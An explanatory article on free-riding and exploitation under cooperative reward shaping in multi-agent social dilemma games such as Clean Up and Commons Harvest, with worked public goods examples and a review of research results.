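# Free-riding and exploitation under cooperative reward shaping: how they arise and how to test for them in social dilemma benchmarks

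## What are social dilemmas, cooperative reward shaping, free-riding and exploitation?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if they all act that way. Researchers who train artificial agents study such situations in small video games, and one of the most widely used is Clean Up. In it, players share a map with an orchard and a river. They get 1 point for each apple they collect. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but cleaning earns no points and works only at short range, so the cleaner has to leave the orchard.

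Agents that learn only from their own points often do badly in this game. One remedy is cooperative reward shaping, which changes an agent's training reward so that it depends on other agents' rewards or on cooperative acts. Shaping often raises the group's total points, but it can also produce agents that benefit from others' work without contributing, or agents that selfish co-players can exploit.

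### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, presented Clean Up as a five-player game. Each episode begins with the waste just past the level at which apples stop growing, so a group in which nobody cleans scores zero. The version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a large suite of multi-agent test games, has seven players. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found that at least two agents must clean at the same time to reduce the pollution in that version. In Guo, Shi and colleagues' *SocialJax* (2025), a faster reimplementation of these games, it takes three. Once enough others are cleaning, any one player does best by staying in the orchard. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good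 provision game* (2025), which deals with human players of Clean Up, describes free-riding as a player spending all its time eating apples while others clean.

In Commons Harvest, which has no river, apples grow in patches. Each is again worth 1 point, and a harvested apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Guo and colleagues give the chance of regrowth as 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none, so a patch never recovers once players strip it bare. A player who finds the last apple in a patch can take it for a guaranteed point or leave it, but leaving it benefits the player only if everyone else leaves it too. The basic map is open to all. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) also describes a Closed variant, in which one player can defend a room full of apples, and a Partnership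 variant, in which defending a room takes two.

The games represent two broad classes of social dilemma, which Hughes and colleagues take from the sociologist Peter Kollock. In a public goods dilemma, such as Clean Up, an individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. In a commons (or common-pool) dilemma, such as Commons Harvest, an individual is tempted by a personal benefit that depletes something everyone shares. Cooperation requires active work in the first class and restraint in the second, so a player who stands still contributes nothing in Clean Up but conserves the apples in Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues note that their seven Commons Harvest agents, once they shared all reward equally, would have been better off if one of them had harvested alone while the other six stayed in an empty corner.

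Most versions also give players a beam to use on one another, but its effect varies. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the beam imposes a fine, so a group whose players fine one another heavily can end with a negative score. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, it removes the player it hits for 50 steps. Results from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### How agents learn, and why selfish learners do badly

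In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into actions) so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. It tries to maximise its total reward over the episode, usually counting later reward slightly less. To cooperate in a game like Clean Up, the agent has to learn to go to the river, face the pollution, clean it, and come back. Researchers call a dilemma in which cooperating takes a sequence of actions like this a sequential social dilemma.

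In independent learning, each agent learns from its own observations and reward, and treats the other players as part of the environment. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call such an agent a naive learner because it ignores how its behaviour may change what the others learn. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, often with one neural network controlling every player. Willis and colleagues avoided this so that agents could learn different behaviours. According to McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, most work on games with partly conflicting interests had used either self-play or training in fixed groups. Both methods expose an agent mainly to players like itself. An agent trained this way may never have met a determined free-rider, so there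 is little reason to expect it to have learned how to respond to one.

Selfish learners do badly in these games first because each player bears only part of the cost of its actions. The player who harvests an apple in Commons Harvest keeps the whole point, while all players share the cost of slower regrowth. Each player's share of that cost shrinks as the group grows. Willis and colleagues saw this effect when they trained selfish agents in increasingly large groups. With two to four players, all training runs kept good results, but with five to seven, the agents quickly ate all the apples and the patches died.

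The long delay between taking an apple and the resulting damage adds to the difficulty, because learning algorithms are poor at connecting the two. Clean Up also has a coordination problem, since an agent that tries cleaning alone sees no apples as a result and so has no reward to learn from.

In the *SocialJax* tests, agents trained on their own reward collected 67 points as a group in the open version of Commons Harvest, against 420 when all shared one reward. In Clean Up they collected 0, against 970. Selfish incentives alone do not explain that zero. Willis and colleagues started their Clean Up agents from a policy that could already clean and harvest, then added players one at a time, and their selfish groups did not collapse. In one recording, three players cleaned at the start, left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and returned to the river only when the apples ran out.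 This was wasteful but still yielded well above zero. Some of the apparent selfishness in Clean Up is probably a failure to discover that joint cleaning increases reward, and shaping may help by making that discovery easier.

### The families of reward shaping

The extrinsic reward is the reward the game gives, here the apples minus any fines. A selfish agent trains only on its own extrinsic reward, while a shaped agent trains on a different reward, which can be built in several established ways.

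The simplest form of cooperative reward shaping is the team reward, which gives every agent the same sum or average of all agents' rewards. When one player eats an apple, the player at the river receives the same reward as the player who ate it.

A milder form is a weighted share, in which each agent gives its own reward one weight and the others' rewards another. Willis and colleagues study a version called reward exchange, where each agent keeps a fixed share of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others.

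Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues adapted from behavioural economics, subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when rewards are unequal. The penalty can include an "envy" term for earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity) and a "guilt" term for earning more (advantageous inequity). The guilt term discourages an agent from earning more than others, whereas the envy term mainly leads agents to fine those who do.

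Social value orientation is a concept from social psychology that McKee and colleagues brought into this field. It gives each agent a target ratio between its own reward and the average reward of the others, and penalizes the agent for missing it. The target is an angle. At 0° the agent aims to have all the reward itself, at 45° it aims for equal amounts, and at 90° it aims for the others to have all of it.

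Payments between agents, by contrast, change the recipient's reward and can leave the payer as selfish as before. Du and colleagues describe agents that give gifts, agents that learn which acts of others to reward, and contracts under which, for example, one player pays another to clean the river. They also describe a scheme based directly on agents' acts, which penalises an agent whose contribution to cleaning is too far from the group's average.

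More sharing does not always raise the group's total reward. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues obtained 1,780 points when a co-player's apple counted half as much as an agent's own, nearly double the total under the team reward. Every agent in those runs trained under the same scheme, so the totals show whether such a group keeps the river clean, but not what happens when a selfish agent joins it.

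### Free-riding and exploitation

Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good while contributing little or nothing to it. Detecting it requires observing how agents behave, including who cleans, who leaves the last apple, and who enjoys the result. Exploitation means that a co-player gains extrinsic reward at the expense of agents who keep cooperating. Establishing it requires comparing rewards to show that the co-player gained and the others lost, and checking that those who lost continued to cooperate.

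Free-riding and exploitation often occur together, but free-riding can occur without exploitation. Consider seven agents in Clean Up that have the same objective and receive the same team reward in training, whoever does the work. One of them may still learn to do almost nothing, because its teammates' work already earns it reward and because, as Du and colleagues explain, an agent cannot work out its own contribution from a single shared reward. Researchers call this a lazy agent. It free-rides on the team's effort, but its interests don't conflict with the team's, and if it stands idle without picking apples, its own extrinsic reward is zero. Its idleness reduces the group's total reward. The usual remedy is a better training signal, and protection against a rival would not help.

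The term "lazy agent" is not used consistently in the literature. McKee and colleagues describe a "peculiar variant" of the lazy agent problem in which agents neglect their own harvest and do the group's chores, which is close to the opposite of free-riding.

A selfish agent placed among six shaped agents that clean regardless of what the others do can stay in the orchard and collect more apples than it would by taking its turn at the river. The other six then either clean more or get fewer apples, so the selfish agent is both free-riding and exploiting them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their own method, writing that "our guilty agents are quite exploitable". Their evidence was indirect, since they inferred this from the fact that cooperation required every agent in the group to have the guilt term.

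Exploitation is also possible without free-riding. A player could do its full share of cleaning and then use the beam to keep the others away from the apples. A co-player can also do great harm without exploiting anyone. In the open version of Commons Harvest, Guo and colleagues found that a single selfish agent severely cut the others' returns by taking the last apples in the patches. But in their tests, an agent whose co-players all cooperated did better by cooperating too, so the selfish agent had also hurt itself. A test that measured only the victims' losses would not detect this.

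The condition that the losers keep cooperating also matters. In the recording by Willis and colleagues, the selfish cleaners stopped cleaning as soon as there was something to eat, so no one could free-ride on them for long. A shaped agent that keeps cleaning no matter how others treat it is far easier to exploit.

### Why extrinsic reward is the yardstick

A shaped agent can do well on its training reward while doing badly in the game. After Willis and colleagues introduced reward exchange in Clean Up, one of their agents became a full-time cleaner and harvested no apples. Its training reward was still positive because it received a share of the reward for every apple the others picked.

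That cleaner may or may not have been exploited, since a division of labour may leave a group better off and still divide the gains very unevenly. The case does show that the training reward would not reveal exploitation if it were there. As an invented example, suppose seven shaped agents take turns cleaning the river and harvest 90 apples each. Each keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the other six. A selfish agent then replaces one of them, never cleans, and harvests 150 apples. The remaining six cover its cleaning shifts and harvest 80 each.

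| | Seven shaped agents | Six shaped agents, one selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per shaped agent (extrinsic reward) | 90 | 80 |
| Training reward per shaped agent | 90 | 88.75 |
| Apples for the seventh agent | 90 | 150 |
| Apples for the whole group | 630 | 630 |

The six have lost 11% of their apples, but their training reward has fallen by little more than 1% because it includes part of what the newcomer takes. An agent that learns from this signal has almost no reason to change its behaviour. The group's total is also unchanged, so researchers have to report extrinsic reward separately for each agent.

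Experiments have produced similar gaps. McKee and colleagues trained all-altruistic groups, with the target set at 90°, in a variant of Commons Harvest. These groups averaged about 1,553 points, against 588 for selfish groups. But they scored only 0.29 on an equality scale that runs from 0 (one agent has everything) to 1 (all have the same), while the selfish groups scored 0.90. Most of the altruists served the group and a few collected the apples. Those who served were still doing well by their own target, because the reward was going to others. No selfish agent was present, so this is not evidence of exploitation by outsiders, but it does show that a group can earn a high total and still divide it very unequally.

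If a player hands over points that the recipient actually keeps, the number of apples each player picked no longer determines who ends up with the most points. The tester then has to report both the points each agent earned from the game and its total after transfers.

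## How does caring about others' rewards change what pays?

Clean Up is too complicated to solve on paper, because what an agent gains by cleaning depends on the state of the river, the layout of the map and what the other players do. A much smaller game with the same conflict of interest lets us calculate exactly how each kind of shaping changes the choice between contributing and free-riding.

### A public goods game with five players

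Five players each hold 1 unit of money and choose at the same time whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. An experimenter then triples the pot and divides it equally among all five, including those who put nothing in. If c players contribute, everyone receives 3c/5, or 0.6c, from the pot. A contributor earns only this 0.6c, while a free-rider also keeps its unit and earns 1 + 0.6c.

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Whole group earns |
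|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 13 |
| 5 | 3.0 | – | 15 |

A player who contributes gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.6 as its share of the tripled unit, a net loss of 0.4. The loss is the same however many others contribute, so free-riding is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. If all five players free-ride, each earns 1, although each would earn 3 if all contributed. Mutual free-riding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

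The contributor loses 0.4, while the other four players gain 0.6 each, or 2.4 between them. Cooperative reward shaping counts some of that 2.4 towards the contributor's training reward.

In any mixed group, a free-rider earns 1 unit more than a contributor. But a player who switches from contributing to free-riding gains only 0.4, because the switch also shrinks the pot. The 0.4 gain tempts a selfish player, while an inequity-averse player reacts to the 1-unit gap.

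### Sharing reward

Let s be the share of its own reward that each of n players keeps under reward exchange. If rᵢ is the extrinsic reward of player i, its shaped reward is

Rᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other players' extrinsic rewards)

By contributing, a player lowers its own extrinsic reward by 0.4 and raises the sum of the others' by 2.4. With five players, its shaped reward changes by

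−0.4s + (1 − s)/4 × 2.4 = −0.4s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.6 − s

Contributing therefore increases a player's shaped reward when s is below 0.6. A selfish player, with s = 1, loses 0.4 by contributing. At s = 0.5, a player gains 0.1. At s = 0.2, its own reward counts as much as anyone else's, so the formula becomes a team reward, and contributing gains 0.4. A lazy agent in this game would be missing reward it could have earned, so its idleness would come from a failure of learning.

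The number of other contributors no longer appears in the calculation. A player with s below 0.6 does best by contributing whether four others contribute or none do, so contributing is now the dominant strategy.

*Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own reward that players can each keep under reward exchange while cooperating is still at least as good for them as defecting, whatever the others do. Here it is 0.6, where players are indifferent between the two. With n players, the level cannot fall below 1/n, because at that share every player is maximising the group's total reward, and each act of cooperation raises that total in a social dilemma as the paper defines it. A low level means that players have to give up most of their reward before they lose the incentive to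 defect. Willis and colleagues later measured levels below a third in Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

For a given multiplier, players in larger groups have to give away more of their reward. With a multiplier of k instead of 3, the same derivation gives a self-interest level of k/n. In a group of ten with a tripled pot, each contributor would get back only 0.3 of its unit, so each player would have to give away more than 70% of its reward.

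A game can also have different thresholds for different amounts of effort. Willis and colleagues describe a version in which players choose how much to contribute, and contributions beyond a certain amount earn a lower multiplier. Suppose the experimenter triples the first half-unit from each player but only doubles the second. The first half-unit is worth contributing when s is below 0.6, and the second only when s is below 0.4. Players who keep half their reward (s = 0.5) would contribute half their money. An observer might take them for partial free-riders, although this contribution maximises their shaped reward.

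Equal sharing can also spread reward more widely than necessary. The 2023 paper compares two three-player games in which a player gains 1 by defecting and provides a total of 3 to others by cooperating. In the first game, the benefit is split between both co-players, and each player can keep at most 3/5 of its reward before defecting becomes the better choice. In the second, the players form a circle and the whole benefit goes to one neighbour. The limit is still 3/5 under equal sharing, but it rises to 3/4 if each player shares only with the neighbour who can help it, because no reward then goes to a player who can't affect the giver.

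The problem is harder when a group does best with one member defecting. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the total reward is 6 if everyone cooperates and 7 if exactly one player defects. Sharing rewards equally can make each of the three outcomes with one defector a Nash equilibrium, but the players still have no way to settle who defects. They can agree on the defector in advance and share unequally, although each then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward. Something similar may happen in Clean Up, so the fact that a player isn't cleaning the river doesn't prove that the group has lost anything.

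### Four shaped players and a selfish one

So far, all players have had the same shaped reward. Now suppose that four players are trained with s = 0.5 and the fifth is selfish. The four still do best by contributing, since their gain of 0.1 doesn't depend on what the fifth player does. They earn 2.4 each, while the selfish player keeps its unit and earns 3.4.

This meets the definition of exploitation because, compared with full cooperation, the selfish player gains 0.4 and each of the others loses 0.6, yet the others keep cooperating. Any of the four cooperators could raise its extrinsic reward from 2.4 to 2.8 by withdrawing its contribution, but its shaped reward would fall from 2.525 to 2.425 because the loss to everyone else, including the selfish player, outweighs its own gain. Training therefore pushes each cooperator to keep contributing.

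With more selfish players in the group, the shaped players earn less but keep contributing. Three shaped players earn 1.8 each, and two earn 1.2 each. A lone shaped player earns 0.6, which is less than the 1 it would get if nobody contributed, while each of its four selfish co-players earns 1.6. The group still earns 7 in total, 2 more than if the shaped player had also contributed nothing.

This exploitation is steady only if each contribution is worth the same no matter how many others are made. In Clean Up, a reward-sharing agent would have little reason to keep cleaning if too few others were cleaning, since its work would benefit nobody.

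### Guilt and envy

Inequity aversion works differently because it responds to differences between players' rewards. The formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, a model of how people behave in economic settings. Writing a for the envy weight and b for the guilt weight, player i receives the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

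Both sums run over all the other players j. The first adds up how far others are ahead of player i, and the second adds up how far player i is ahead of them.

Suppose that m of a player's four co-players free-ride. If the player contributes, its extrinsic reward is 0.4 lower than if it free-rides, and it finishes 1 unit behind each of the m free-riders, which costs it a × m/4 in envy. If it free-rides, it finishes 1 unit ahead of each of the 4 − m contributors, which costs it b × (4 − m)/4 in guilt. The net gain from contributing is therefore

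b(4 − m)/4 − a × m/4 − 0.4

Without envy, this is positive only when b exceeds 1.6/(4 − m). The table compares that condition with the one for reward exchange and shows what an envy weight of 0.5 adds.

| Free-riders among the other four | Reward exchange: contributing pays if | Guilt weight needed, no envy | Guilt weight needed, envy weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s is below 0.6 | above 0.40 | above 0.40 |
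| 1 | s is below 0.6 | above 0.53 | above 0.70 |
| 2 | s is below 0.6 | above 0.80 | above 1.30 |
| 3 | s is below 0.6 | above 1.60 | above 3.10 |
| 4 | s is below 0.6 | no weight is enough | no weight is enough |

The required guilt weight rises because each additional free-rider leaves one fewer contributor to feel guilty towards. When all four co-players free-ride, a fifth free-rider is ahead of nobody, so guilt has no effect. Guilt weights above 1 are also peculiar because a player with such a weight who is ahead of everyone else can raise its utility by destroying some of its own money.

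Five players with a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy each gain 0.1 in utility by contributing when all the others do, the same as under reward exchange with s = 0.5. If a selfish player replaces one of them, each of the remaining four faces one free-rider and loses 0.025 by contributing. Once one of the four stops, the other three face two free-riders and each lose 0.15 by contributing. They stop too, and all five players earn 1.

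The selfish player drives the others to free-ride, so it also ends up with 1, less than the 3 it would have earned by contributing and the 3.4 it earned among the reward-sharing players. The two kinds of shaping give the same incentive to contribute in a uniform group, but when a selfish player arrives, reward sharing leaves the shaped players open to steady exploitation, while moderate guilt lets cooperation collapse.

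Exploitation returns when the guilt weight is higher. With a weight of 0.6, four guilty players tolerate one free-rider, and they each earn 2.4 while it earns 3.4. With a weight of 0.9, three guilty players would tolerate two free-riders and earn 1.8 each, while the free-riders earn 2.8 each. The guilt weight determines how many selfish players a group can contain before the guilty players stop cooperating. Hughes and colleagues inferred that their guilty agents were exploitable from the fact that every agent needed the guilt term, but a collapse of cooperation would explain that need at least as well.

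Envy makes contributing less attractive whenever someone free-rides, because a contributor then earns less than the free-rider. With a guilt weight of 0.6, contributing alongside one free-rider is worthwhile only if the envy weight is below 0.2. According to Hughes and colleagues, Fehr and Schmidt argue that envy weighs more than guilt for most people. Under that assumption, contributing alongside one free-rider requires a guilt weight above 0.8, and contributing alongside two is never worthwhile. Envy without guilt cannot make contributing worthwhile in this game. It could help only through punishment, and these five players cannot punish one another.

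Inequity aversion can even discourage a contribution that a selfish player would make. Suppose that the experimenter multiplies one abler player's unit by six and that nobody else contributes. The player gets back 1.2 by contributing, a gain of 0.2, but the other four earn 2.2 each and finish 1 unit ahead of it. With an envy weight above 0.2, it prefers to keep its unit. In a related theoretical result, Kölle, Sliwka and Zhou show in *Heterogeneity, Inequity Aversion, and Group Performance* that when inequity-averse group members differ in ability, equality of wealth can reduce contributions below the level that selfish members would provide.

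These thresholds apply to a game with a single decision and cannot be carried over directly to Clean Up. There, players pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single instant would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore apply the formula to a running record of each player's reward:

eᵢ(now) = γλ × eᵢ(one step ago) + rᵢ(now)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes an agent value later rewards less, and λ helps determine how quickly old rewards fade from the record. Each agent can observe everyone's record and receives a penalty at every step based on the differences, so a single apple can cause penalties over many steps. With an invented value of 0.95 for γλ, the penalties from an apple that put its owner ahead of everyone would add up to about 20 times the guilt weight. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with a guilt weight of only 0.05 and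 an envy weight of 5. That guilt weight would be far too small to have any effect in the five-player game.

### Private preferences and binding transfers

The reward-exchange formula can describe two arrangements. In the first, a designer gives an agent a private preference by training it on a mixture of its own and others' rewards, while every player keeps the points it earned. In the second, the players agree to a binding transfer of points. Willis and colleagues proposed reward exchange as this second kind of arrangement. They note that shaping an agent's preferences often leaves the source of the additional reward unexplained, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt such preferences.

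When all players are shaped alike, both arrangements create the same incentives. They differ when the fifth player wants only its own points. With s = 0.5, its choices are as follows.

| Arrangement | Fifth player's points if it contributes | Fifth player's points if it free-rides | Points for each of the others if it free-rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other four have a private preference | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
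| The other four have a binding agreement among themselves | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| All five have a binding agreement | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.525 |

Under the agreement among all five, a free-rider has to hand over half of its 3.4 and receives 1.2 from the others, leaving it with 2.9. Contributing is now better for a player who cares only about its own points. A private preference doesn't have this effect, because it changes only the incentives of the agent that has it.

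An agreement among only four players protects them no better than their private preferences would, because the player outside it still shares in the pot without contributing. Each signatory still gains by contributing as long as it keeps less than 0.6 of its reward, since the benefits to the other three signatories outweigh what it gives up.

Whether a selfish player would join depends on what happens if it refuses. If the other four will contribute anyway, it earns 3.4 outside the agreement and 3 inside, so it stays out. If the agreement takes effect only when all five accept it, and the players are otherwise selfish, refusing leaves everyone with 1, so joining is better. Willis and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in Chicken, a two-player game in which each player does best by defecting if the other cooperates. A player who expects cooperation can earn 4 by defecting but only 3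 under the agreement that would resolve the dilemma. Training some agents to cooperate unconditionally can therefore weaken a selfish player's reason to accept a binding transfer.

Binding transfers also need a currency that all players value equally and some means of enforcement. Possible means in the 2023 paper include legal contracts, self-executing contracts in computer code, and programs that inspect one another before acting on their owners' behalf. In a simulation, a researcher can instead apply the formula to every agent's training reward. If the researcher later adds a selfish agent, the result depends on whether the transfer also applies to the newcomer's points. If it does, the test measures how well an agreement works once everyone has accepted it. To test exploitation by outsiders, the researcher has to let the newcomer keep everything it earns.

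### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers also use "reward shaping" for something that doesn't involve caring about others. It gives an agent extra rewards as hints, in order to speed up learning, and the best-known version is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state of the game, with higher numbers for more promising states. Each time the game moves from one state to the next, the agent receives the extra reward

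F = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses in learning. An agent receives a bonus for reaching a promising state and pays for leaving it. When these extra rewards are added up over a whole run of play, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. The total is the same whatever the agent does along the way, so no course of action becomes better or worse relative to another. In a game that ends, this requires the final potential to be fixed, usually at zero.

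Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this argument to several learners. If the other players' policies are fixed, the extra reward shifts the value of all an agent's policies by the same amount, so its best response stays the same. The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same, regardless of how many agents receive the extra reward. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that, for agents that choose actions by comparing their estimated values, the shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates.

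In the five-player game, a designer could pay a player 0.5 for putting its unit into the pot and take back 0.5 when the experimenter divides the money. The player would still be 0.4 better off free-riding. If the designer never took the bonus back, the player would gain 0.1 by contributing and the dilemma would disappear, but the extra reward would no longer be potential-based. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that only potential-based rewards are guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged in every game.

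Potential-based shaping can still influence which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe route, worth 9 to the pair, and a risky one, on which they receive 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured mismatching reduced it to zero, but the agents settled on the safe route rather than the mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. They did learn to mismatch when given a large bonus for it that was not potential-based.

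The selfish version of the five-player game has only one equilibrium, in which nobody contributes, so potential-based shaping can't steer the agents to a better one. With a guilt weight of 0.5, a player does best by contributing if everyone else contributes and by free-riding if everyone else free-rides, so there are two equilibria. Potential-based shaping might then help the group learn to contribute. Games with repeated interaction can have cooperative equilibria even for selfish players, who may cooperate to avoid later retaliation. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma in which a shaped agent led an unshaped one to behaviour with a higher average reward.

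In Clean Up, a potential that rose as the river became cleaner would reward an agent immediately for cleaning, even if it cleaned too little for apples to grow. That could help agents discover the value of cleaning. But if all the agents had the same potential, those in the orchard would receive the same bonus whenever someone else cleaned, and every agent would lose that bonus as pollution returned or the episode ended. Agents would therefore still benefit from leaving the cleaning to others.

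Recent work still relies on this distinction. *ARMS* (2026), a method for automatically generating shaping rewards in games where rewards are rare, cites Devlin and Kudenko's result after warning that reward shaping can change which policies are optimal. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, applies it to cooperative shaping. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma receive the sum of their rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, but the game is now a different one. He accepts that this may be the right engineering decision, but argues that researchers who make it should report that they have changed the problem, not just found a faster way to solve it.

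## Why do some agents stop contributing when reward is shared?

Agents trained on a team reward sometimes become idle even when, as in the five-player game, they would earn more by contributing. We can find out why by checking whether an idle agent's own training reward would rise if it started contributing. If so, the agent has failed to learn. Otherwise, it has an incentive to stay idle, and a better learning method would only make it stay idle more reliably.

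### How a team reward can teach an agent to do nothing

An agent's own actions account for only a small part of a team reward. Suppose that each of seven agents in Commons Harvest collects a number of apples that varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, independently of the others. One agent tries a new route that brings it 3 more apples per episode without reducing anyone else's harvest. If it trains on its own reward, it has to detect a gain of 3 against a standard deviation of 10. If it trains on the sum of all seven rewards, the gain is still 3, but the standard deviation is 10 × √7, or about 26. The number of episodes it needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it needs about seven times as many. Averaging the rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks the gain and the standard deviation equally.

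When reward is shared, an agent receives reward for its teammates' work whatever it does itself. Learning algorithms make an action more likely when more reward than expected follows it. While its teammates are improving, the team reward keeps rising, so an agent that happens to stand still may learn to associate standing still with good results. With enough data this effect averages out, because standing still doesn't cause the rise. But an agent that becomes idle early tries useful actions less often, so it collects less of the data that would correct the mistake.

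Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the lazy-agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* and described a different mechanism. They trained pairs of agents under a central controller that chose both agents' actions to maximise a team reward. In some cases one agent did all the work. That agent had learned something useful first, and the other agent's experiments got in its way and lowered the team reward. They compare this to a two-player football team in which the weaker player usually misses and so learns to stop shooting. That player is right not to shoot at its current skill level, but it never becomes good enough to help.

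The same paper treats reward from teammates' actions that an agent cannot see as a separate problem, which it calls spurious reward. Later work often uses "lazy agent" for both problems.

### Working out who earned the reward

Researchers call the task of tracing a reward back to the actions that produced it credit assignment. Sunehag and colleagues' method, value decomposition, learns to split the team's expected future reward into one part for each agent:

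Q(all histories, all actions) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far, aᵢ is its next action, and Q is an estimate of future reward. The training algorithm compares the sum with the team reward and corrects all the parts together. Each part depends only on one agent's observations, so it cannot easily predict rewards from events that agent never saw. The part for the agent that saw those events predicts the rewards better, so training gradually moves the credit there. After training, each agent chooses the action with the highest value in its own part.

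Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition on seven two-player tasks, with ten runs of each. In Fetch, the pair earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. An agent's estimated value rose just before its own delivery, although both agents received the same reward. Overall, value decomposition performed much better than central control or independent learning from the team reward.

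When the Fetch map had only one corridor, so that the agents could block each other, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same network. With a shared network and a label for each agent's role, the pair learned the task perfectly. Sharing a network makes it harder for one agent to become permanently idle while the other works, because whatever one learns, the other learns too. But sharing a network caused problems in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

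These were team games with no conflict of interest. When Guo and colleagues applied value decomposition to social dilemmas, it beat selfish training in Commons Harvest, but they report no such gain in Clean Up. They attribute the poor results in the harder games to the method's simple sum of the agents' separate values. In Clean Up, one agent's cleaning may be worth nothing unless others clean too, and a simple sum cannot represent that dependence.

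Another approach, the difference reward, pays each agent for the difference its presence makes:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

G is the team's total reward, and G₋ᵢ is what the total would have been without agent i's contribution. In the five-player game, if the other four contribute and the fifth player's reward is the group's total, that player gets 15 for contributing and 13 for doing nothing. Its difference reward is 2 for contributing and 0 for doing nothing. Contributing earns 2 more under either reward, so the incentive is the same, but the difference reward removes the 13 points the player would have received anyway. However, Sunehag and colleagues point out that calculating the difference reward requires knowledge of the whole system.

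Difference rewards can also fall to zero when agents duplicate one another's work. Suppose that two cleaners are enough to keep the river clean, and that a clean river is worth 90 apples. If three agents clean, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets a difference reward of 0, although the apples would disappear if all three stopped. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. It gives each of the three cleaners 30. But it also rewards the third cleaner for work the team didn't need, and it takes a lot of computation, because a team of seven has 128 possible subgroups to evaluate, counting the empty one.

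### Lowering the share that agents keep

In 2025, Willis and colleagues tested how much reward selfish agents have to share before they change their behaviour. They used groups of seven agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Each agent had its own network and learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that limits how much each update can change a policy. They trained one agent first, added others until there were seven, and only then introduced reward exchange. They lowered s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, through nine values from 0.77 to 0.14, at which the seven agents split all reward equally. At each value, they trained the previous policies for another 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

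The researchers deliberately started the agents with selfish policies. Agents that cooperate after this start must have abandoned selfish behaviour, which is stronger evidence that cooperation is advantageous than if they had learned to cooperate from scratch.

To estimate the self-interest level, they found the value of s with the highest average group reward. They then used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, to identify the values that did significantly worse. Their estimate is the largest s that did not do significantly worse. The table gives the average group reward near the estimates, with standard deviations across the five seeds in brackets.

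| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 (504) |

In Commons Harvest, the group reward nearly doubled when s fell from 0.33 to 0.29. The standard deviation also dropped sharply, because all five groups had recovered from overharvesting by s = 0.29. Willis and colleagues therefore put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, the group reward improved more gradually, and they put the level between 0.25 and 0.29.

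The difference between the two games is less certain than it looks from these ranges. Willis and colleagues counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for Clean Up at s = 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same estimate as Commons Harvest.

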